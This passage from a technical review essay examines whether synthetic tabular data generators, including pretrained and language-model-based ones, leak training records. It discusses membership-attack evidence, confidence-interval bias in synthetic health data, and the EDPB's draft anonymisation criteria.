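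This is a worst-case result about specially built tables. Adult contains no digital signatures, and AIM gets a trend score of 0.95 on it at ε = 1. The difficulty also comes from having to produce rows, so a publisher who only wants the two-column frequencies can add noise to each one and release those instead of a synthetic table.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2020) gives the strongest theoretical reason to think that utility may sometimes require memorization. Suppose a tenth of the population belongs to 1,000 equally small groups, and the answer to a yes/no question is the same for everyone in a group but can't be predicted from other groups. In a training set of 10,000, each small group has one member on average, and about 37% of the groups have exactly one. A predictor that memorizes those single members will be right about future members of their groups, who make up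 3.7% of the population. A predictor that ignores them has to guess and will be wrong half the time, which lowers its overall accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. Differential privacy with a small ε forces a predictor to largely ignore single members.

Feldman's result assumes that there are many such groups and that their answers can't be predicted from the rest of the data. It applies to predictors, which must remember one person's answer, so it does not show that a synthetic table must contain near-copies of whole rows. On Adult, AIM's 98% at ε = 1 suggests that there is little to gain from remembering individuals. But errors in very small groups would barely change an overall F1 score, and in a hospital's records those groups could be patients with rare diseases.

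## Pretrained models: claims of better quality and better privacy at once

The noise needed for differential privacy reduces data quality most in small tables, which ordinary generators also memorize most easily. Pretraining might ease both problems, because a model that has already learned typical column patterns from other tables or from text may need to learn less from the records in the small table.

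Many pretrained models generate rows by in-context learning. The user puts some real rows in the model's input, and the model produces new ones without changing its weights. Byun, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Risk In Context* with two language models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They gave each model the table's name, the column names, summary statistics and real rows, and asked for more rows in the same format. They also tested TabPFN v2, a tabular model pretrained on millions of artificial tables. It predicts one column from others, so it can build a row by filling in one column at a time.

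### Why pretraining might reduce copying

A generator trained from scratch on a few hundred rows can lower its training error by memorizing them. Han, Lu and colleagues (2026) tracked this on the Adult dataset in *Breaking the Quality-Privacy Tradeoff in Tabular Data Generation via In-Context Learning*. With 200 or 400 training rows, TabDDPM and CTGAN began to produce rows too close to the training rows before the quality of their output had levelled off, so stopping training early enough to avoid this would have meant accepting lower quality.

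Pretraining can remove that shortcut. The developer randomly splits each pretraining table into context rows and query rows, and trains the model to generate the query rows from the context rows. The two sets describe different people from the same population, so copying the context rows would not lower the error. If the context rows include a 41-year-old nurse who earns $38,214, the query rows probably don't include an identical person but may well include other nurses with similar pay.

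Language models are instead trained to predict text, where names and numbers often recur, so repeating a string from earlier in the input is often correct. Byun and colleagues point out that the real rows appear verbatim in every prompt and that nothing stops the model from reproducing them.

### DiffICL

Han and colleagues built DiffICL, a generator based on context and query rows. They collected 826 real tables from Kaggle and the UCI repository and made five versions of each by shuffling the rows and columns. An existing table model, LimiX, turns every cell into a list of 192 numbers. A diffusion model then learns to remove noise from the encoded query rows, given the encoded context rows.

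For a new table, DiffICL uses 30% of the training rows as context. It uses the other 70% to train small decoders, one per column, which turn the 192 numbers back into values such as an age or an occupation.

The tests covered 14 tables with 259 to 10,535 training rows. Quality is the ML efficacy of XGBoost, measured by AUC for classification and R² for regression. The privacy measure comes from the DCR share p:

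distance score = min(1, 2(1 − p))

A score of 100% means no sign of overfitting. For each competing generator, Han and colleagues tried several training lengths and kept the one with the best average of quality and distance scores, which gave the competitors a fair chance. The last column below gives the DCR share implied by the average score, which is approximate because the score has a ceiling.

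| Generator | Quality | Distance score | DCR share, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffICL | 74.0 | 76.1 | 62% |
| TabSyn | 71.4 | 66.3 | 67% |
| TVAE | 68.6 | 72.7 | 64% |
| TabDDPM | 68.1 | 61.9 | 69% |
| TabDiff | 64.8 | 73.2 | 63% |
| CTGAN | 42.8 | 70.3 | 65% |

An XGBoost model trained on the real rows scored 76.9. CTABGAN+, a refinement of CTGAN, had the lowest quality score, 36.5. GReaT produced usable rows for only nine of the tables. On those nine, it scored 61.9 on quality and 73.4 on distance, compared with 70.2 and 74.4 for DiffICL.

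DiffICL's lead in quality is convincing. It also came first with three other types of predictor, and a version pretrained only on the target table scored 57.0, compared with DiffICL's 74.0. Its lead in privacy over TabDiff is much smaller, about 1.5 percentage points in DCR share, and the DCR share can miss people who are badly exposed.

Pretraining also seems unlikely to have produced the privacy lead. When Han and colleagues increased the number of pretraining tables from 50 to 826, quality rose from 58.4 to 74.0, but the distance score barely changed, from 76.8 to 76.1. DiffICL therefore scored well on distance even with little pretraining. The split of the training rows may explain that score, since most of the people in the table never serve as context and each decoder outputs only one column.

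Han and colleagues also ran a membership attack with shadow models on four small tables. The attack's AUC was 0.51 to 0.56 against DiffICL and 0.51 to 0.58 against TabDiff, and the differences were within run-to-run variation. On one table, TabDDPM leaked clearly more (0.69, against 0.54 for DiffICL). But the attack may work better on some of DiffICL's training rows than on others, which these averages would not show. If its AUC were 0.7 for the 30% of rows used as context and 0.5 for the rest, the overall figure would be only 0.56. Separate results for the two groups would show whether the context rows are at risk.

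Across the 14 tables, the shape score had a correlation of only 0.48 with the ML efficacy of XGBoost, so it accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in efficacy. The correlations for trend, alpha-precision and beta-recall were also below 0.6. Han and colleagues therefore judge quality by prediction alone, and their evaluation doesn't show how well DiffICL preserves the relationships that global utility measures.

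### Digits repeated from the input

*When Tables Leak* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) tests for a kind of copying that distance measures can miss. The test treats each row as text and counts the single-character changes needed to turn a real row into the most similar synthetic one. A real row that needs unusually few changes was probably among the examples in the model's input.

Two numbers can be similar in digits but not in value, or the reverse. Salaries of 48,213 and 98,213 differ in one digit but are 50,000 apart, while 49,999 and 50,000 differ in every digit but are only 1 apart. The test requires only the synthetic table and the real rows in question.

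The experiments used 35 public tables, with 32, 64 or 128 example rows and three repetitions, for 315 runs per model. Five of the tables were too long for Llama, and TabPFN failed on one. The AUC measures how well the string test distinguished the example rows from other real rows.

| Model | String test, all runs | String test, 20 worst runs | ML efficacy (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
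| TabPFN v2 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Llama and TabPFN leaked markedly, and they also had better utility and generally better fidelity. GPT-4o mini leaked little. Even its 20 worst runs are unremarkable, because with 32 examples and 32 other rows, chance alone typically shifts an AUC by about 0.07. The 20 highest of 315 results would therefore be near 0.60 even without serious leakage, but chance cannot explain an AUC of 0.97.

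One of the most striking results needs a further check. On a table of baseball statistics, the string test perfectly separated TabPFN's 128 examples from the other rows, while attacks based on distance failed. Ward and colleagues attribute such leaks to digit-by-digit generation, but TabPFN fills in whole values. A synthetic row that repeated all the digits of a real row would also be close to it by ordinary distance, so the distance attacks should have worked too. Partial copying may explain the result, but so might a difference in how the software formatted the examples and the other real rows. Running the test on a synthetic table made from other examples would show which, because the AUC should fall to about 0.5 if copying is the cause.

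The results from Ward and colleagues give little support to their further suggestion that leakage grows with model size. TabPFN is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, yet it leaked more than GPT-4o mini. Among the models they fine-tuned on whole tables, REaLTabFormer, which is built on the small language model GPT-2, had a string-test AUC of 0.65, while a version built on the much larger Mistral 7B had 0.53. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not carry over to current ones.

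One defence makes unlikely digits more likely during generation. For REaLTabFormer, it cut the string test's AUC from as much as 0.79 to about 0.55 with little loss of fidelity, but it doesn't guarantee protection against other attacks. The string test also failed against a differentially private language model, but predictors trained on the rows that model generated did no better than guessing.

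### The same attacks on ordinary generators

Byun and colleagues earlier used the same 35 tables and row counts to compare the three pretrained models with four generators fitted to each small sample. They ran 13 membership attacks on every synthetic table and kept the highest AUC for each. These highest AUCs averaged 0.83 for SMOTE, 0.67 for Llama, 0.63 for TVAE, 0.62 for TabPFN, 0.60 for TabDiff, 0.59 for GPT-4o mini and 0.58 for CTGAN.

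Pretraining did not generally improve privacy in this comparison. TabPFN and GPT-4o mini leaked about as much as the ordinary neural generators, and Llama leaked more. The absolute figures overstate the leakage, because the highest of 13 noisy results will usually exceed 0.5 even for a generator that leaks nothing. This bias affects all the generators, so their ranking is more reliable than the figures themselves.

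Leakage fell as the number of rows increased. Llama's figure was 0.71 with 32 rows and 0.63 with 128, and TVAE's fell from 0.67 to 0.59. Some of the fall must be because chance affects larger samples less.

Byun and colleagues also changed the prompt settings for Llama on the four tables with the worst leakage. Asking for rows in batches of 10 lowered the AUC from 0.81 to 0.70. They describe such settings as preserving more than 90% of fidelity, but the score for correlations between columns fell from 0.23 to 0.04. Llama had mostly stopped producing rare values, which protects unusual people but also leaves them out of the synthetic data.

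### GReaT with 100 rows

*StructSynth* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares fourteen generators on six tables with 100 real rows each. In the paper's own method, also called StructSynth, GPT-4o mini uses the column names, example rows and measured associations to propose a graph of which columns depend on which, then generates the columns in the graph's order. A simpler method, CLLM, prompts the same model with the rows and filters its output.

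| Generator | Synthetic rows nearest to a training row | Average fidelity rank | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GReaT | 90% | 4.2 | 69.3 |
| TabSyn | 61% | 6.8 | 69.6 |
| CLLM | 51% | 10.8 | 73.4 |
| StructSynth | 51% | 9.5 | 75.0 |

Utility here is the score of a predictor trained on the real and synthetic rows together. A predictor trained on the 100 real rows alone scored 71.5, so adding GReaT's rows made the predictions worse.

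GReaT ranked second of the fourteen on fidelity, and Liu and colleagues describe it as "essentially reproducing training records". A share of 90% could mean that 80% of the rows were near-copies, or that all the rows lay somewhat closer to the training data. Overfitting on this scale is alarming in either case.

GReaT looked much safer in other studies. Its distance score in the DiffICL comparison corresponds to a share of roughly 63%, and its average AUC in the string test was 0.53. Those studies used larger tables, and Han and colleagues chose GReaT's training length partly for its distance score. It is therefore hard to judge a generator's privacy without knowing the size of the table and the length of training.

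StructSynth makes a claim much like DiffICL's, reporting the best utility and the best privacy rank of the fourteen methods. Its privacy evidence is again a distance share, and its fidelity was below average. Utility can be high despite below-average fidelity because the fidelity measure covers only pairs of columns and the predictor was also trained on the real rows.

### A language model that writes the generator

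*Creation begins with understanding* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the language model to write programs that generate the table. Its method, TabSSD, first fits decision trees that predict each column from the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a summary of the trees, including the type and range of each column and which columns help predict it, but no records or original column names. It then writes ten Python programs. The data holder runs them locally on the real rows, and the software discards programs that are slow or have too high an estimated risk of re-identification. From the rest, it keeps the one with the lowest error on single columns and pairs of columns.

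TabSSD had the best average rank (2.17) of ten methods across 12 tables and six measures. However, the software selected each program using three of those six measures, which favours TabSSD in the ranking.

Withholding the records reduces what the language model's provider learns, but it does not limit what readers can learn from the finished table, because the chosen program works with the real rows and can reuse their values. A column's range in the summary can also reveal the highest income in the table. Li and colleagues measured privacy by DCR and the re-identification estimate, and left formal privacy protection to future work.

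People can read and edit the programs, which is a practical advantage over a neural network. In the program for Adult, Li and colleagues removed sex as a predictor of occupation and adjusted the income probabilities, which halved the gap between the shares of men and women with high incomes.

### What a fair comparison needs

Leakage tends to rise with quality, so a claim to improve both quality and privacy is hard to judge when the generators differ in quality. In the fine-tuning tests by Ward and colleagues, REaLTabFormer had the highest string-test AUC (0.65) and the highest ML efficacy (0.92). TVAE and a generator built on the language model Qwen 2.5-3B both had an ML efficacy of 0.88, so their string-test AUCs of 0.50 and 0.56 are easier to compare.

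Han and colleagues came close to this kind of comparison on Adult and two other tables, with 200 training rows each. They plotted quality against the distance score for TabDDPM, TVAE and CTGAN at many stages of training, and DiffICL did better than any point on the three curves. Replacing the distance score with the AUC of a strong attack would make the plot much better evidence.

Evaluators should also run the same attacks on every generator, including some suited to each type of model. TVAE appears to leak nothing in the string test, but it leaked as much as TabPFN when Byun and colleagues tried 13 attacks.

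The comparison should cover several table sizes, perhaps from 100 to 10,000 rows, because a method that does best with 100 rows may lose its advantage when ordinary generators have enough data. Han and colleagues varied the number of training rows but reported only quality in that experiment. Each method also has to generate the same number of synthetic rows. When Ward and colleagues generated ten times as many rows with REaLTabFormer, the string-test AUC rose by up to 0.20.

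### Public tables in the pretraining data

A pretrained model may have seen the test table during training. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, studied Tabula-8B, a language model fine-tuned on about four million tables. They found that one of the tables on which it predicted best, about women's employment in the United States, had all its test rows in the training data. Removing duplicates does not solve this, because the same records circulate under different column names.

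Asking a model to recite a table is a poor test of whether it has seen the table before. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to complete 250 rows of Adult, and none completed any row correctly. They then used multiple-choice questions, such as which of five rows is real, and found signs of prior exposure for four of eight popular tables. However, they count a model as exposed if it does better than random guessing, which it could do through common sense, for example by guessing that a "Husband" is male. Their comparisons with altered versions of each table help to separate prior exposure from common sense.

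A generator that saw the original table during pretraining can appear better than it is on both quality and privacy. Quality looks better because the model draws on that table as well as the examples. Privacy can look better if the training and holdout rows were both in the pretraining data, because the model may then reproduce rows from both sets equally often, and a test that compares the two sets will find no difference. Ward and colleagues add that private fine-tuning cannot protect records that the model has already learned from.

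Han and colleagues checked by hand that none of their 14 test tables was among the 826 used for pretraining. A full check would also include searching for renamed copies and examining the data used to train LimiX. TabPFN was pretrained on artificial tables, so prior exposure to the test tables cannot explain its leaks.

Liu and colleagues took a more reliable approach by including two tables published after the language model's training data ended. StructSynth still had the best utility on both. On one of them, a table of salaries, replacing the column names with meaningless labels lowered R² from 0.56 to 0.46. The model could not have memorized that table, so part of StructSynth's advantage probably came from the model's general knowledge about jobs and pay, which pretraining is supposed to provide.

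## Health records: small groups, confidence intervals and the decision to release

A hospital that wants to share a synthetic version of its records has to decide whether the table is accurate enough for research and safe enough to release. Medicine has no agreed set of scores for either decision. Bayrem Kaabachi and colleagues reviewed five years of studies on synthetic medical data in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They explain in SYNTHIA's *Scoping the Landscape* that they sorted the measures into four groups: broad utility (fidelity), narrow utility (usefulness for a specific task), fairness and privacy. Most studies covered only one or two. Kaabachi adds that some measures have no clear practical meaning, which makes it nearly impossible to choose the best generator for a given use.

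*Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research*, a cardiology paper, describes a review in which most of the studies did not evaluate privacy risk. The paper also says there is no robust and objective way to decide whether a synthetic table differs enough from the real one to count as truly anonymous.

### What privacy experts agreed on

*A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) reports three rounds of anonymous voting by 13 experts, who agreed on ten recommendations. One is to stop using similarity between real and synthetic rows on its own as a privacy measure, which fits the evidence that tables can pass distance tests and still leak personal information. The panel preferred to measure whether an attacker can tell that someone was in the training data, and whether an attacker can infer something sensitive about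 that person.

Both are easy to misread. Many studies report membership attacks as an F1 score. If a share p of the people tested were in the training data, an attacker who ignores the synthetic table and declares everyone a member gets

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Guessing that everyone is a member gives an F1 score of 0.67 when half of the people are members and 0.04 when 2% are. An F1 of 0.67 can therefore mean a serious leak or none at all, so the panel wants evaluators to report the score relative to that guess.

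Membership of an HIV table is sensitive because it reveals that someone has HIV. But the usual membership test compares patients in the table with other HIV patients, so it simulates an attacker who already knows the targets' diagnosis. To measure the more harmful attack, in which the attacker learns the diagnosis, the evaluator would have to include people without HIV.

For inferences about a sensitive attribute, the panel endorses comparing an attacker's accuracy on people in the training data with its accuracy on people outside it, as Golob and colleagues did. But the level of accuracy matters as well as the difference. An AUC of 0.9 for predicting a diagnosis in the first group and 0.6 in the second points to a leak. AUCs of 0.4 and 0.1 differ by the same amount but do not point to a leak, because both are worse than guessing.

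The experts did not agree on how much leakage is acceptable. They were uncertain about the one threshold that reached the final vote, a relative F1 of 0.2. They also recommended testing differentially private tables with the same methods unless ε is close to 0, because larger values are hard to interpret. These tests are a sensible extra check, but a failed attack cannot replace the differential privacy guarantee.

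The panel was small and purely technical. One of its members, Khaled El Emam, helped design the study and owns shares in a company that bought his synthetic data business. However, the recommendations mostly call for stricter testing than usual, so they do not obviously favour sellers of synthetic data.

### Why the intervals come out too narrow

Medical researchers often want to estimate an effect, such as how much a drug lowers the risk of death, and to know how uncertain the estimate is. ML efficacy measures neither. Suppose a model predicts death from age alone. Doubling the estimated effect of age leaves the patients in the same order of risk, so the AUC does not change.

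Researchers usually express uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. For an average, the interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people.

Suppose a hospital has blood pressure readings for 400 patients, with a standard deviation of 20. The standard error of the average is 20/√400, or 1. The true population average is 130, but the average in this sample happens to be 131. A good generator trained on this sample draws 400 synthetic patients from a distribution with an average of 131. Their average might be 132.

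The synthetic average therefore contains two errors, one from sampling the real patients and one from sampling the synthetic ones. Each has a variance of 1, so the true standard error is √2, or 1.41. A researcher who treats the synthetic patients as real calculates a standard error of 1, and only 83% of the resulting 95% confidence intervals contain the true value. A test at the 5% level would wrongly reject the true value 17% of the time.

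Generating more rows makes this worse, because the usual formula treats them as new evidence:

| Synthetic rows | Standard error from the usual formula | True standard error | "95%" intervals that contain the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 83% |
| 4,000 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 45% |
| 40,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 15% |

For n real and m synthetic rows, a simple correction is

corrected standard error = usual standard error × √(1 + m/n)

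This gives the true standard errors in the table. Generating more synthetic rows cannot bring the error below 1, the figure for the real data.

### How often real intervals miss

Decruyenaere, Decruyenaere and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, tested the correction on Adult. They treated its 45,222 complete rows as the whole population, drew 200 samples of 5,000, and made a synthetic table of 5,000 rows from each sample. Then they counted how many 95% intervals contained the population value:

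| Source of the rows | Average age | Average age, corrected | Effect of age on income | Effect of age on income, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real sample | 95.5% | – | 98.0% | – |
| synthpop | 83.5% | 95.0% | 70.5% | 87.0% |
| CTGAN | 12.2% | 13.2% | 59.4% | 77.2% |

Whenever a 95% confidence interval misses the true value, the matching test wrongly rejects that value, which is a false positive. For average age, the false-positive rate was 16.5% with synthpop and 88% with CTGAN, instead of 5%.

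synthpop's result for average age is almost exactly what the blood pressure example predicts, and the correction fixes it. CTGAN's average ages varied almost 16 times as much from run to run as the usual formula implied, whereas the correction widens the intervals by a factor of only 1.41. It assumes that the generator's errors shrink as fast as ordinary sampling error, and CTGAN's did not.

Training a generator on more real data does not necessarily make inference from its synthetic data more reliable. In simulations of a small clinical table, Decruyenaere and colleagues found that the usual formula understated the standard error of average age in CTGAN's synthetic data by 46% with 50 patients and by 79% with 5,000. The therapy's effect on death almost disappeared from the synthetic data at both sizes. The researchers had tuned CTGAN to match single columns, which improved its score on that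 measure but did not preserve the treatment effect. Three generators with differential privacy had similar problems with inference.

These results do not cover diffusion models or language models. Decruyenaere and colleagues expect the same problem there, because such models also optimise a general criterion rather than the accuracy of a particular estimate. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They advise data holders to find out which analyses people will run and, if the aim is inference, to use a generator based on a specified statistical model. This is risky if the model is wrong. In the simulations, synthpop overestimated the average of a skewed biomarker by 7% with 50 patients and by 2% with 5,000.

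### Repairs and their limits

An older remedy is to publish several synthetic tables and use the differences between them to estimate the extra uncertainty, but each additional table increases the risk of disclosure.

Later work tries to correct the estimates themselves. *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (2024) warns that uncorrected confidence intervals may never contain the true value, even in large samples.

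Researchers also use synthetic rows to supplement real ones. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) warns that treating the two alike can produce bias and invalid conclusions. According to *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026), methods with guarantees exist for only a limited range of estimates, and most of them fill gaps in partly observed real data. These methods are little use to an outside researcher who has only a synthetic table. The safest option for that researcher is to develop the analysis on synthetic rows and ask the data holder to run it on the real ones, as the US Census Bureau proposes for its synthetic survey.

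### Rare diseases and small groups

Suppose a disease affects one patient in 1,000, so a hospital table of 5,000 patients contains about five cases. The number of cases varies by chance in the real table and again in a synthetic table of the same size, even if the generator reproduces the observed rate perfectly. Together, these two sources of variation typically put the synthetic count about 3 cases, or 63%, away from the expected five. For a condition with 500 expected cases, the typical error is about 6%.

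The same five patients are also easier to expose. If four of them average 40 years old and the fifth is 80, the fifth raises the group's average age from 40 to 48. In a group of 500 where the other 499 average 40, one 80-year-old would raise the average by less than a month. If a table reproduced the small group's average exactly, anyone who knew the other four patients' ages could work out the fifth's.

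Stadler and her colleagues found that patients with rare or extreme values in the Texas hospital records were severely exposed. *Safeguarding biomedical AI* names rare diseases, small subgroups and long patient histories as particular concerns because their patterns can be distinctive.

Protection often makes the accuracy problem worse. Noise that hardly affects a count of 500 can overwhelm a count of five, and removing outliers protects those patients but excludes them from the research. In *A case study comparing anonymized and synthetic health insurance claims data*, findings that depended on rare events were especially vulnerable. The study suggests that protected versions of small tables with many columns are better for planning research and developing methods than for drawing clinical conclusions. It also found that one form of conventional anonymisation gave more consistent protection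 than synthetic data, so synthetic data is not necessarily the safer choice for a hospital.

But not everyone in a minority is at high risk. Pilgram and colleagues point out that a patient may have an unusual combination of age and postcode but a common diagnosis that the combination does not help predict. They therefore recommend testing every record, not just a group chosen in advance as vulnerable. Yao and colleagues' attacks on Adult support this, since selecting outliers missed at least half of the exposed people.

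An average over all patients can hide a high risk to a small group. *Balancing Privacy and Utility in Child and Adolescent Mental Health Services Research* reports attacks on 1,546 real control records. Attempts to single out a patient succeeded for 0.4% of the records using one attribute and 5% using several. The paper describes these risks as low, but 5% is about 77 records. Whether the synthetic table leaked information depends on how much better the attacks work on patients in the training data than on these controls. Whoever decides on release also needs to consider which patients are at risk.

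### Personal or anonymous in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data, so a hospital can share an anonymous table much more freely. Producing the table still involves processing personal data, and for health records the hospital needs both a legal basis and an exemption from the general ban on processing health data.

In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the GDPR, adopted the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The draft does not classify all synthetic data as personal or all of it as anonymous. Under the draft, data is anonymous if it does not relate to a person whom someone could identify by means "reasonably likely to be used". The chance of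 identification must be insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero. Whether data is anonymous can also depend on who holds it, because one holder may have extra information that another cannot get.

The EDPB sets out three criteria, and data that meets all of them counts as anonymous:

- *No Record Isolation:* the data contains no unique combination of values that relates to a single individual.
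- *No Linkage:* nobody can match a record to other data about the same individual.
- *No Inference:* nobody can use the data to learn something specific and meaningful about an individual that they could not learn from general knowledge or data about the wider population.

Data that fail one criterion are not automatically personal, but they require further analysis. On this wording, a synthetic row can be unique without failing the first criterion, as long as it does not relate to a real person. The EDPB discusses synthetic data mainly under the inference criterion, because someone can query the table with what they know about a person and learn something new.

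Its test for such inferences closely resembles the experiments in earlier sections. Let D be the original data, D′ the same data without John Smith's record, and A the process that produces the synthetic table. If an attacker can infer John Smith's diagnosis equally well from A(D) and A(D′), the inference comes from knowledge of the population. If the attacker can infer it only from A(D), the table relates to him. Most generators are random, so a single pair of tables could differ by chance, and an evaluator would need many runs, as in a shadow-model attack.

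The EDPB also requires protection for every individual. A table is not anonymous if the risk is insignificant for 4,999 patients but not for the last one. An average distance or average AUC cannot show that every patient is protected. However, an attack counts as effective only if someone could act on its result. In one of the draft's examples, an attacker infers salaries for a whole workforce, gets one right and is confident of that, but cannot tell which one. The EDPB does not consider this attack effective. An AUC slightly above 0.5 for one patient is therefore evidence of leakage, but does not necessarily make the table personal data.

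### What regulators ask for, and what a score can settle

In *Protecting patient privacy in tabular synthetic health data*, Pilgram, Ko and colleagues (2025) found only three privacy regulators with specific guidelines on synthetic data. All three accept that synthetic data can fall outside privacy law if the remaining risk is very low, but none gives a complete set of thresholds.

| Regulator | Privacy evaluation | Thresholds |
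|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (2023) | Required | No specific figure |
| Singapore (2024) | Recommended as good practice | Examples taken from conventional anonymised data |
| South Korea (2024) | Recommended, with a review by at least three experts | A preferred value for one example measure of linkage |

The three regulators also expect checks on data quality and on bias or misleading results. In the UK, an organisation must check for and correct bias if it uses synthetic data for decisions with legal or health consequences. A hospital could therefore have good reason not to use a synthetic table for choosing treatments, even if the table passes a privacy test.

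Scores can be part of the evidence for a legal judgement. A strong attack that identifies a patient with confidence can show that a table is unsafe. If strong attacks fail on every record, that supports a claim of anonymity, especially alongside a differential privacy guarantee. But measures that capture all the legally relevant aspects are still a subject of research, according to *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care*.

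A score calculated from the table cannot show who will have access to it, what else they know, or how much effort they could put into an attack. Shadow-model attacks assume an attacker with unusual resources. That assumption suits an audit, but the legal question is whether anyone who might obtain the table is reasonably likely to have those resources.

Lawyers and researchers also disagree about which facts to consider when judging anonymity. In SYNTHIA's *Navigating the Grey Zone*, researchers from the risk-management company DNV propose judging whether data is "anonymous enough" by an attacker's opportunity, motivation and effort. The EDPB's later draft warns against relying on a lack of motivation, which is hard to prove and can change, but allows evaluators to weigh the value of the data against the cost of an attack. The draft also does not treat a contract forbidding re-identification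 as equivalent to a legal ban.

The judgement can change after release. The EDPB expects identification to become easier as attacks improve and more outside information becomes available, and recommends periodic reassessment. A hospital that keeps the synthetic table on its own servers can restrict access when a new attack appears, but it cannot recall copies of a table it has published for download.
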